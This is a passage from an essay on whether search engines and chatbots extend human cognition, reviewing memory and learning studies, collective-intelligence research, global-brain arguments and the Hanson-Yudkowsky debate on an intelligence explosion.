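Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which describes building "hybrid thinking systems" as part of human nature. On this view, using a chatbot is a new case of something people have always done with tools. But You On AI Encyclopedia's *Extended Cognitive Hygiene* quotes Clark as writing that people "need to become better estimators of what to trust and when". This is sensible advice, but it fits poorly with the condition that Otto accepts his notebook automatically, because the more carefully people judge a source, the less it resembles their own memory.

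Others doubt that the old categories fit. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place writing with a generative AI system between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend outside the person. Their term "midtended" captures a real difference from search, which mostly returns text that is recognisably someone else's. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, worry that such systems will probably replace students' thinking instead of extending it.

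Zhao (2026) proposes a stricter test in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*. To count as part of someone's cognition, an AI system must adapt to that particular person while the person adapts to it, over at least six months. Taking it away must also harm the person's performance more than switching to an equivalent tool would. Zhao says that spell-checkers fail, and an ordinary search engine would probably fail too, because it learns mostly from crowds and many users could switch to a rival without much loss.

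Zhao also proposes a way to tell whether an ability has moved into the tool or disappeared, which is to test the person and the tool together on new problems. If they do at least as well as the person once did alone, the ability has moved. If the pair and the unaided person both do worse than that, it has been lost. Zhao reports no such test, but the proposal is a useful standard for the experiments that psychologists have run.

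### Remembering where to look

Couples often divide up the work of remembering. Clark and Chalmers mention that the basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, while his wife Nell rarely forgot them. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for such arrangements, in which each partner can forget a good deal as long as they remember who knows it. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner investigated whether people treat computers as such partners in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011).

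In one experiment, people read and typed easily remembered statements, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The researchers told half of them that the computer would save the statements and the other half that it would erase them. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could remember, and those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more. Further experiments involved 62 students at Columbia University. The computer saved statements in folders with names such as "Facts" and "Items", and people were better at remembering where to find a statement than at remembering the statement itself.

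People in the experiments seem to have put less effort into remembering what they expected to find again, which is often sensible. The two groups differed only in what the researchers had told them, so one presumably had as good a memory as the other. These results support a more modest conclusion than the one Wegner gave in an interview with Harvard Magazine (*Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*), that "We become part of the system and we end up trusting it." The British Psychological Society (BPS) pointed out that the study did not involve the internet, and that people might have behaved the same way if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend.

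Reports that the study failed to replicate refer to a different experiment in the same paper. In that experiment, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons, and then named the colour of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in memory. A word already on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour. After hard questions, participants were slower to name the colours of words like "Google", as if they had begun thinking about looking up the answer.

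In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment with 234 people, as part of a project that retested 21 social science findings from *Science* and *Nature*. They found no significant effect. Sparrow objected to several details, including that the new team showed a number once per block of words instead of before each word, and used computer terms chosen in 2006, which she considered obsolete. For *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020), Hesselmann changed the design to meet her criticisms and tested 117 people in Germany.

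Hesselmann analysed the results of the 89 participants aged 44 or younger. They took 71 milliseconds longer over computer words than over other words after easy questions, but 4 milliseconds less after hard ones. This was the opposite of the predicted effect, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, so there is little reason to believe that a hard question automatically makes people think of Google. Neither replication tested whether people remember less of what they expect a computer to save.

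*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, gives some support to the general idea. The effects were stronger on phones than on computers, and weaker among people who already knew more. The second finding matters more for the claim that search engines make their users more intelligent, because people who already know a subject can use the web to add to their knowledge, while beginners may be more inclined to use it as a substitute for knowledge. But the review covers people's opinions of their own abilities as well as their memory, so its results are not a single measure of memory loss.

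### Whose knowledge is it?

People who look something up may come away believing that they already knew it, or nearly did. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported in 2015 that searching the internet for explanations made people rate their own knowledge more highly, even on questions unrelated to what they had looked up. Adhikari (2026) writes in *Doom Researching* that people mistake access to information for knowledge "in the head".

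Adrian Ward found much the same in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), which describes eight experiments with 1,917 participants. People who answered general knowledge questions with Google's help became more confident in their own ability to think and remember. They also wrongly expected to know more on a later test without the internet. This is the clearest sign that they mistook the ability they had with a search engine, which was real, for one they would keep without it.

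These studies measure what Ward called "cognitive self-esteem", meaning how highly people rate their ability to think, remember and locate information. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access to Search Tools*, had 164 American undergraduates rate themselves both with and without access to search. Ratings rose with access, and rose most among students who started with low ratings. The larger rise among these students may partly be a statistical artefact, because people who give an unusually low rating on one occasion tend to give a more typical one on the next.

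Some of the increase in confidence is justified. One part of the scale measures people's confidence in their ability to locate information, and a search engine does make them better at that. The increase is a mistake only where people credit themselves with better memory or thinking.

Akgun and Toker also describe an experiment by Hamilton and Yao in which one group had to answer a ten-item quiz with Google, another had to answer it without Google, and a third got no instruction either way. The Google group rated their own abilities higher than the other two groups did. Ratings were also higher when people used a familiar device, perhaps because they notice a familiar phone less. Kahn and Martinez, however, compared Snapchat messages, which disappear, with ordinary text messages and found no difference in memory or cognitive self-esteem. Knowing that a message will remain available may not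 be enough to produce these effects.

Under the extended mind thesis, the confusion could be a good sign, because someone who no longer notices where memory ends and Google begins has arguably integrated the two very well. But it also makes people worse at judging what they can do alone. They need that judgment when the connection fails or when they have to decide whether to check an answer.

### Looking for what one already believes

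A search engine can supply information that ought to change someone's mind, but it usually responds to the words the person typed. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025), Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky found across 21 studies, on subjects such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, that people's existing beliefs influenced their search terms. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful may search for its risks, while someone who thinks it is healthy may search for its benefits. Both get relevant but one-sided results, and a search for the effects of caffeine would have given them more reason to change their minds.

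The effect appeared on Google and on AI-powered search. Encouraging people to allow for how narrow their searches were had limited success. Changing the search tool to give broader results worked better, and people then revised their beliefs more.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that access to everyone's knowledge makes a person reason better. The searchers could have found what people who disagreed with them knew, often with a single query, but they had no reason to look for it. An engine that matches each query more closely, which is what people usually mean by a better engine, might even make the problem worse. But the experiments with broader results suggest that a designer can improve people's reasoning a little without making them better at searching.

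### Learning with a chatbot

Since chatbots became common, researchers have compared them with web search as ways of learning. Because a chatbot does much of the work of searching for the user, these comparisons can help show what that work contributes to learning. They cannot show whether search makes people more intelligent than they would be with no tool.

People reliably spend less effort while they are using a chatbot, but their answers are not always better. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) had students use either ChatGPT or Google to recommend what to do about nanoparticles in sunscreen, an unsettled question. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort but gave weaker arguments for their recommendations.

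Using both a chatbot and web search may work best. In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) divided 96 vocational students into three groups of 32. One group used only a chatbot, another used only web search, and the third used both. They told all the students to verify what they found, and tracked their eyes to see whether they looked at the sources. The chatbot-only group finished fastest and trusted the tool most, but checked least. The group with both tools checked most and did best on a new task similar to the first, with an average score of 87.

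Students who more often looked at sources and compared them tended to score higher, while those who trusted the tool more did not. This suggests that automatically accepting a tool's output is a poor sign of good thinking, whether or not it is a good test of what counts as part of the mind. But all the students kept their tools during the new task, and Ma and colleagues do not treat the scores as a measure of lasting ability. We also do not know how many students would have checked anything without being told to.

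*Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026) tested what people remembered after using a search engine or a language model. The researchers recruited 60 people in Quebec and had each answer 12 short essay questions, for example on the main environmental threats to sea turtles. Half used Google with its AI summaries switched off. The others used Phi-3, a small language model, and could check its answers on the web. About half an hour after the last essay, everyone took a surprise memory test without any help. Four people were excluded because of problems with recordings and a questionnaire, which left 56 in the analysis.

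| | Web search (29 people) | Chatbot (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the essays, with the tool | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| Average score on the memory test, without it | 50.6% | 43.3% |
| Self-rated effort, out of 5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The chatbot users wrote equally good essays with less effort. They remembered somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to establish a seven-point gap or rule one out. Memory scores differed more within the chatbot group. The 17 people who had checked at least one answer on the web averaged 51.2% on the memory test, about the same as the web searchers, while the ten who had checked nothing averaged 29.8%. Checking may have helped people remember, but they chose whether to check, and people who check may remember more anyway.

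Whichever tool they used, people who pasted more of their answers straight from the screen remembered less, and those who visited more websites remembered more. A search engine doesn't guarantee the useful kind of effort, since the web group copied nearly half of its essay answers outright.

Much larger experiments do favour web search. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from a chatbot or from web search and then, in some of the experiments, wrote advice for a friend. The chatbot users tended to come away with shallower knowledge, even when both groups saw the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the chatbot's finished summary, which leaves people with little to discover and piece together themselves.

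infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from found chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy than web search users' advice, and were less willing to follow it. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad concludes that summaries taught people less in virtually every way that matters.

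That is rather strong for tasks of this kind. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the early experiments used imaginary situations, and that participants were paid the same however good their advice was. Someone with a sick child or a leaking roof might question the chatbot more closely. But the result held in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants. It is also compatible with the smaller study in Quebec, which tested memory of single facts, such as one human activity that harms turtles, because a person can remember one fact from a summary and still be unable to give good advice.

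### After the tool is gone

Other experiments suggest that people remember more when they do more of the work themselves. Marois and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ju in which people read an article, wrote a summary and then answered five questions from memory. Those who had AI help with the summary recalled 25.1% less than those who had no help. People who did their own writing but had a chatbot guide their reading recalled 12% less. In another study they describe, Kosmyna and colleagues had people write essays with ChatGPT, with internet search or with no aid. The ChatGPT users had more trouble quoting from their own essays, though Marois and colleagues find it hard to draw conclusions from a test of exact quotation.

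The evidence from whole courses is more encouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis by Wu and Yu found that chatbots can improve learning over the longer term, especially among university students. A course usually has teachers, exercises and examinations, which give students many occasions to use what the chatbot told them. In the short experiments, people often had no reason to remember anything after handing in their answers.

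Search clearly improves performance on questions that somebody has already answered, and people who work through several sources often learn something that stays with them. Its effect on reasoning is much less certain. None of these researchers tested people unaided on a new puzzle whose answer nobody could look up, the kind of test that divided the readers of Hanson's blog. To settle that argument, they would need to follow similar people with different search habits for months or years, and give them unfamiliar problems at the beginning and the end, once with a phone and once without. They would also need to assign the habits at random, because people who search a great deal may already differ from others, but few volunteers are likely to give up searching for a year.

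## When is a network of people and machines an intelligence of its own?

Francis Heylighen's argument does not need the person at the keyboard to become any cleverer. He places the intelligence in the whole network of people, computers and links, which he calls the global brain. In 2012 he argued that Google answers questions well because it uses two stores of human intelligence. One is what people have published, and the other is what they have chosen, by linking to some pages and clicking on some results but not others. The first store contains the answers, and the second helps to pick out the good ones. Heylighen concluded that the network of people and machines is already intelligent, perhaps superhumanly so, and that nobody needs to build a stand-alone AI to get there. (He also doubts that such a machine could improve itself very far in isolation, but that is a separate argument.)

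The second store of knowledge, people's choices, is less obvious than the first, but there is good evidence for it. Bertics, Chrastil and Carlson (2026), in *Dynamic signatures of collective knowledge through navigation in a network*, analysed 70,770 attempts at a game in which players race from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. A player might get from "Book" to "Ocean" through "China" and "Arctic". The players never communicated, yet those who passed through the same article tended to stay together for several clicks, while simulated players who chose links more or less at random scattered at once. The number of links on an article explained 51% to 71% of the variation in how much the simulated players' routes branched, but only 24% to 36% for real people. So people's clicks reflect shared ideas about how subjects are connected, not only which links are available. Those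 ideas are imperfect, since players often miss the shortest route.

Heylighen's account of where Google's answers come from is therefore well supported. It is harder to show that a network containing human intelligence is itself intelligent. A full football stadium also contains a great deal of human intelligence, but we wouldn't expect the crowd to solve problems together. The web does better because it has ways of combining what people know. Whether that makes it a superhuman intelligence depends on how capable we think such an intelligence must be, and on what we require of a group before we count it as one thing.

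### How high is the bar?

If "superhuman" means more capable than any one person, superhuman intelligence is very old. Glen Weyl, an economist quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), says it is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a pencil, which takes so many skills to make that no one person could easily learn them all.

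In *The Emerging Scholarly Brain*, the astronomer Michael Kurtz (2010) describes people and their networks as an evolving "super-organism". He thinks computer networks have added something new because they store messages as well as carry them, while the telegraph and television only carried them. He estimated that information technology had become about a trillion times more powerful in 60 years, and thought that another 60 years of such growth might make the super-organism incomprehensible to us. He was extrapolating from hardware, though, and a trillion times the computing power need not mean a trillion times the ability to solve problems.

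In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom counts firms, gossip networks, academic communities and even "humankind as a whole" as ways of increasing intelligence, as *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out. But he reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* therefore says that they are "only in a limited sense". Today's web and its users don't qualify either, because they are among the current systems that a collective superintelligence would have to outperform.

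Bostrom uses "current" to mean the early twenty-first century. He remarks that humanity today might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers. If each age can set its own standard, nothing special has to happen when a group meets it, and a system that counted as superintelligent in 2014 might be ordinary by 2100. The explosion claim depends more on how fast a group is improving and whether its improvements help it improve further.

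Bostrom thinks networks and organisations can improve a good deal. According to *SRG 4*, a guide for a group reading his book, the main ways are better communication, better incentives, less bureaucracy and better ways to pool information. Search engines are an example of the last, and Bostrom considers the internet as a whole a candidate for reaching superintelligence through such improvements.

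But adding people helps only with some kinds of work. A second guide, *Superintelligence 5*, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Collective intelligence works best on tasks that split into parts people can do at the same time. Bostrom distinguishes it from speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but faster, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. He thinks any of the three could eventually produce the others, so a collective might invent a speed or quality superintelligence.

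### Loose and tight integration

Bostrom illustrates loose integration with an imaginary planet that has our communication technology and a million times our population. Hundreds of thousands of people as gifted as Newton or Einstein would be alive at once, and science would presumably advance much faster. The planet might count as a collective superintelligence, but it would still be a very large number of separate people. Bostrom thinks they might eventually become a single mind if they were integrated more and more tightly.

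People are hard to integrate tightly because communication is slow and takes effort. A group of five contains 10 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 101 contains 5,050. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that low bandwidth is why large organisations usually need deep hierarchies, in which information passes up and decisions pass down. Groups of AI systems might escape this limit. A search engine gets around it differently, since its users don't talk to one another. They leave pages, links and clicks for others to use, as ants leave scent trails. This lets billions of people contribute, but they remain loosely integrated because each of them receives only a few finished pages at a time and has to read them.

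Vernor Vinge suggested in 1993 that the internet could "wake up". In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, Bostrom asks whether it could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". In the version he finds more plausible, this results from years of work rather than an accident. Many people improve search algorithms, data formats and software agents until the web has everything it needs for explosive growth except "one crucial ingredient". When somebody adds it, the system could "blaze up with superintelligence".

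Bostrom gives only weak support to the idea that the internet could wake up, calling it "at least conceivable", and he doesn't say what the missing ingredient might be. He also observes that this route merges with the ordinary one of building an AI. An internet that woke up would still depend heavily on engineers' work, so it is a poor example of greater-than-human intelligence arising without design.

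### A hundred and one voters

We still need a way to decide when many minds count as one intelligence. Four tests seem reasonable: the group should get better results than its best member, be good at many kinds of task, have common goals, and be able to act on them. A group can pass some of these tests and fail others.

A group can easily outperform its best member. If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the rest, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls at least about two standard deviations below average. This is an example of the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. The group needs someone to count the votes, but it doesn't need a leader or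 any discussion.

Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues explain in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) that if *n* individuals make estimates with unrelated errors, the variance of the average estimate's error is that of one individual's error divided by *n*. This helps to explain why a flock of homing pigeons finds a better route than a pigeon flying alone.

The majority's accuracy depends on the voters' errors being unrelated. Suppose that half the time the 101 voters judge for themselves, and the other half they all follow one source that is also right 60% of the time. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% of cases, or about 79%. Although the source is as reliable as each voter, following it half the time makes the group wrong in about 21% of cases instead of 2%.

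Even if only a minority of voters copy others, the group can become much less accurate. In the table below, a fixed number of voters always copy the same source, which is right 60% of the time, and the others judge independently.

| Voters who copy the source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 31 | 61% |
| 51 | 60% |

With 31 copiers, the group is hardly better than one person. When the source is wrong, 51 of the other 70 voters must be right to outvote the copiers, which rarely happens when each has only a 60% chance of being right.

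Now suppose that all 101 people look up the question and believe the top search result, which is right 90% of the time. Their votes amount to one opinion counted 101 times. Each person has improved from 60% to 90%, but the majority has got worse, from 98% to 90%. A search engine can therefore make every member of a group better informed and the group more likely to be wrong.

Following Google's top result can be a sensible way of following a crowd, since the result is itself partly the product of many people's earlier judgments. This works only to the extent that those judgments were independent, and people click on the top link partly because it is at the top. Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky found that people who disagree tend to type different queries, so not everyone sees the same result. But people who get different results because of their existing beliefs are likely to keep their old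 errors.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) defines collective intelligence as a group's ability to do a wide variety of tasks, a definition it takes from a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues. This is more demanding than accuracy at one task, since a jury that is right 98% of the time may be bad at everything except voting.

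Woolley and her colleagues borrowed their method from research on IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single number, the general factor. To find out whether groups also have a general factor, Woolley's team put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, of 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. That factor also predicted how well the groups played draughts against a computer.

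More surprisingly, groups with cleverer members scored only slightly higher. Across the two studies combined, the group factor had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the cleverest member. Its correlation with the members' average skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes was a little stronger, at 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored worse, with a correlation of −0.41.

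Other researchers have disputed nearly all of this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and reported in 2017 that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no evidence that taking turns to speak was important. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data, including Woolley's, and argued that the data did not support a general factor. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis had already failed to find the factor in groups that worked together online, though an earlier study of online groups had found it.

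In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This is the largest body of evidence, but the team included some of the people who first proposed the factor, and any flaws in the original studies' tasks also affect the pooled analysis. Some groups are probably better than others in general, but it is unsettled how much of this is due to having clever members.

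Even on the most favourable reading, Woolley's experiments provide little evidence about a global brain. The groups had at most five members, who talked to each other, whereas searchers number in the billions and mostly never meet. Nobody has given the web and its users a similar set of tests. A search engine would do well on range of subjects, since it can help with both fleas and film actors. It would do less well on range of tasks, because it finds what people have written but can't negotiate or settle a moral disagreement. The web as a whole would do better, because it includes places where people argue, write software together and edit an encyclopaedia.

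### Goals and action

Searchers have no common goal, unlike jurors, who share the goal of a correct verdict and have a court to carry it out. One searcher wants to get rid of fleas, another wants to know who was in *Ghost*, and a spammer wants to show them both an advertisement.

Pooling doesn't require a common goal. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that self-interested traders can produce useful prices, and that a pigeon cannot completely free-ride on its flock's navigation, because by flying with the others it influences where they go. Web search is similar, because a person usually has to click on something to use the list of results, and that click contributes to the system. This solves the problem of getting people to help, but it leaves open whose goals the whole system serves.

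Vinge took up this question in later talks, where he called computer networks plus humanity the path to superhuman intelligence that was "most obviously a big win". He proposed classifying "group minds" as if they were new kinds of animal. They could have anything from two members to seven billion and last from a few seconds to forever, so two strangers lifting a pram up some steps might qualify. Vinge also asked who governs a group mind, how fast it can change its goals and how quickly it responds, which are good questions about any candidate. His possible governors include the members themselves, a charismatic leader, a company and another group that manipulates it. He thought that a commercial service was the most common form and allowed for networks whose members do not know that they belong, and web search fits both descriptions.

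*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the question of speed with an imagined theft of chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than any other person could. The company may have been cleverer than any individual in deciding where to post staff and what to tell them, but it made those decisions months or years earlier. Google likewise can answer in a fraction of a second only because earlier users have already clicked on results.

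| | Better than its best member? | Many kinds of task? | Common goals? | Able to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 independent voters | Yes, if each is usually right | No | Yes, a correct answer | Only if someone carries out the verdict |
| A large company | Yes, at work it can divide up | Yes | Yes, though staff have their own too | Yes, often slowly |
| Wikipedia's editors | Yes, in range of knowledge | Mainly one, writing reference articles | Largely | Yes, on their own site |
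| A search engine and its users | Yes, in range of knowledge | Mainly one, finding things | No, the company and each user have their own | Through the company and individual users |
| All people and computers together | Yes | Yes | No | Only through its parts |

By these tests, an ordinary company has a better claim to be one intelligence than humanity with all its computers. Heylighen could fairly reply that common goals are too strict a requirement, since a person can have conflicting desires and still have one mind. But a person usually has to settle the conflict before acting, since nobody can walk north and south at once, whereas different parts of humanity constantly act on conflicting goals at the same time.

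Vinge was more hopeful about large groups. He argued that computers that supported people's everyday judgments in real time would make the public "the most powerful intellectual player of 2013-2019", though he worried that people would hand over their moral responsibility to such systems. The public does not seem to have acted as a single player in those years. He also welcomed very large group minds with broad goals, except nationalistic ones, and was encouraged that Wikipedia had survived people who wanted to wreck it. Bostrom is more guarded, noting that a more collectively intelligent society need not be better off or even wiser.

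### Schneider's global brain

The philosopher Susan Schneider gives the most detailed recent argument that people are becoming parts of a larger intelligence. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) puts AI at the centre and people at the edges, whereas for Heylighen most of the intelligence comes from the people. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until there are "hyperintelligent" systems.
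2. At least one of these becomes a global brain, a system of worldwide reach that adapts as it goes and includes or works with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in it, both sending it information and receiving feedback.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider counts an AI system as hyperintelligent if it outdoes people in every way or is a "savant", far better than people at some things and worse at others. Language models are already savants, so she considers the first premise true. She also considers the third true, because social media platforms learn from what their users do and change what they see next. She is less sure about the second, but expects it to come true within five to ten years if it hasn't already.

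The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, because two things can influence each other continually without one being part of the other. A farmer and the weeds he keeps pulling up respond to each other, but he is not part of the weeds. Adams and Aizawa raise the same objection to the extended mind. Schneider defines a node so broadly that a humidity detector can be one, so being a node does not show that someone contributes any thinking. She accepts that using a laptop probably does not extend a person's mind, although she thinks a well-integrated brain implant could.

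Schneider's comparison with living bodies suggests a stricter standard. When cells form an animal, they lose much of their freedom, and the animal gains abilities the cells lacked. Schneider calls this loss "dissolvence", a term she takes from the chemists Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier. By this standard, most people are only loosely attached to any global brain because they can stop using it, though she rightly points out that someone whose office does all its editing in Google Docs can't easily opt out.

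Her definition also doesn't require a global brain to have goals of its own. It must draw on a large part of the internet, have many of the abilities of a human brain and contain nodes such as data centres, sensors and people. It must then either pursue its own goals or be under an organisation's control, which she calls being "leashed in". Google's search engine, language models and other services might soon qualify as a leashed-in global brain, if they don't already. But in that case "global brain" means little more than a very large AI service with many users, and a company designed that service.

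The autonomous version would be much more significant. Schneider fears that it could emerge from AI services that rival companies built separately and that nobody controls as a whole. She cannot say whether one exists, partly because governments may run secret systems that draw on the public ones. This possibility makes the second premise very hard to test, since a lack of evidence could always be explained by the system being hidden. It would be easier to test if Schneider specified something outsiders could look for, such as coordinated behaviour across several companies' services that none of them intended.

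Even then, it might be unclear what had done the coordinating. One app can belong to several networks at once, and Schneider doubts that even specialists could say where one network ends and the next begins. Heylighen avoids this difficulty by including everyone and everything in a single global brain, but that leaves no other to compare it with.

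## Has the intelligence explosion already begun among people and their machines?

People and their machines may be improving themselves in the way Good described even if they do not form a single mind. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, and readers including Tim Tyler joined in. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for sudden, runaway growth in ability, after the sound of gas catching fire. Much of the argument concerned a plan that Douglas Engelbart had published in 1962.

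### Engelbart's plan

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed using computers to help people understand complex problems faster and solve some that had seemed insoluble. He treated a person as one part of a system that also includes tools, language, working methods and training, and wanted to improve the whole system. In one example, an architect designs a building on a screen while the computer works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

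The order of the work mattered more than any one tool. Engelbart advised researchers to go for the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. He therefore wanted to start with computer programmers, who could use a better programming tool to write an even better one, unlike architects, who couldn't use a better screen to build the next screen. He called this the "regenerative" feature of his plan. The researchers would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong".

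He recommended letting a group of four to six people improve their own programming however they chose. They should build rough tools quickly, because the first tools would help them make the harder ones. If they saw no obvious gains after a year or so, they should bring in more science.

Engelbart thought this work could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely". He compared the gains he expected with those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. In a passage written as fiction, three people with the new tools are perhaps ten times as effective as three without them. He presented all this as a hypothesis to test, and much of it depends on the assumption that a person's intelligence is probably not what limits their effectiveness today. If that assumption was wrong, the gains from better tools and methods would stop once the person's own thinking became the bottleneck.

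### A firm that outruns the world

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools of one kind often help people improve tools of another kind, and sometimes the chain leads back to the first. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another especially well, and it plans to spend millions on a burst of improvement. It will keep nearly all the results to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought such bursts usually ran out quickly, and that only three in human history had made a large, lasting change in the world economy's growth rate.

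The closest real example he knew of was Engelbart, though he noted that Engelbart had never talked of taking over the world. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Their tools had not made them extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

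On Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributed this to how tools develop. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

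Some readers thought the real UberTool already existed. One wrote that Engelbart had pretty much succeeded, with a lot of help from others, since the internet, Google and the world's computers were exactly the kind of tool he had wanted. The reader argued that engineers could hardly place two billion transistors on a new chip without using the best existing chips, and that Google had brought many people to the blog who were interested in AI but had never heard of its authors. The reader concluded that if we regard civilisation as one mind, its intelligence is exploding right now.

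This reply changes the question. UberTool was supposed to win a race against everyone else, whereas a whole civilisation has nobody to race against.

### Tyler's wider definition

Tyler answered that reader with a link to his earlier essay, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. In it, he objects that Good tied the explosion to a machine far cleverer than any person. He thinks it requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and that people and their machines together are such a system.

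Tyler's best evidence comes from how people make machines. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without advanced machinery. When Tyler started programming, he wrote everything in machine code and spent much of his time squeezing it into 32 kilobytes of memory. Software later took over most of that work, along with rearranging code, finding errors and running tests. He argues that networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, and that both the machines and the networks are improving. This is his reply to people who say the explosion cannot have started because humans design the machines and individual humans are not getting cleverer.

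He did not expect a sudden speed-up when people finally left the process. He thought they would review the machines' code less and less often as they came to trust it, and that machines would be writing most of the code by then anyway, as they now do at the leading AI companies. But a comment under one of Yudkowsky's posts, probably also by Tyler, describes humans dropping out of the loop as one of the few dramatic developments still to come, because the loop could then run closer to full speed. If people are slowing it down that much, most of the explosion has yet to happen. Tyler seems to accept this in *Technology Explosion*, where he writes that the wider growth of technology has only just started and that its physical limits appear to be a long way off.

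In a video also called *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler defines an explosion as exponential growth due to a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb. He says the intelligence explosion began hundreds of millions of years ago. His essay quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian period.

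Brain size is weak evidence for a chain reaction, because natural selection can enlarge brains even if the brains contribute nothing to the process. A commenter who was probably Tyler answered that animals choose their mates partly with their brains, so each generation's brains influence the next. Another reader replied that this influence adds little if the animals are choosing mates for being funny. Size is also a rough measure of intelligence. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that our ancestors' brains grew because extra brain tissue had become more useful, presumably thanks to better wiring. If so, the growth does not directly show how much intelligence a larger brain provides.

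A company satisfies Tyler's definition whenever it reorganises its research department for the better. He accepts this, and in *Against The Singularity* he calls companies self-improving intelligent systems. But in another talk he says that companies do not really qualify as superintelligent, because they are not clever enough across a wide enough range of problems. So he is claiming that growth is under way, which could be true even if no superhuman mind exists yet. He does not specify in his definition how large the improvements must be or whether they must continue.

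### The multiplier

Yudkowsky took the multiplier *k* from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, a little at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky gives *k* in that run as 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the radiation would have levelled off again.

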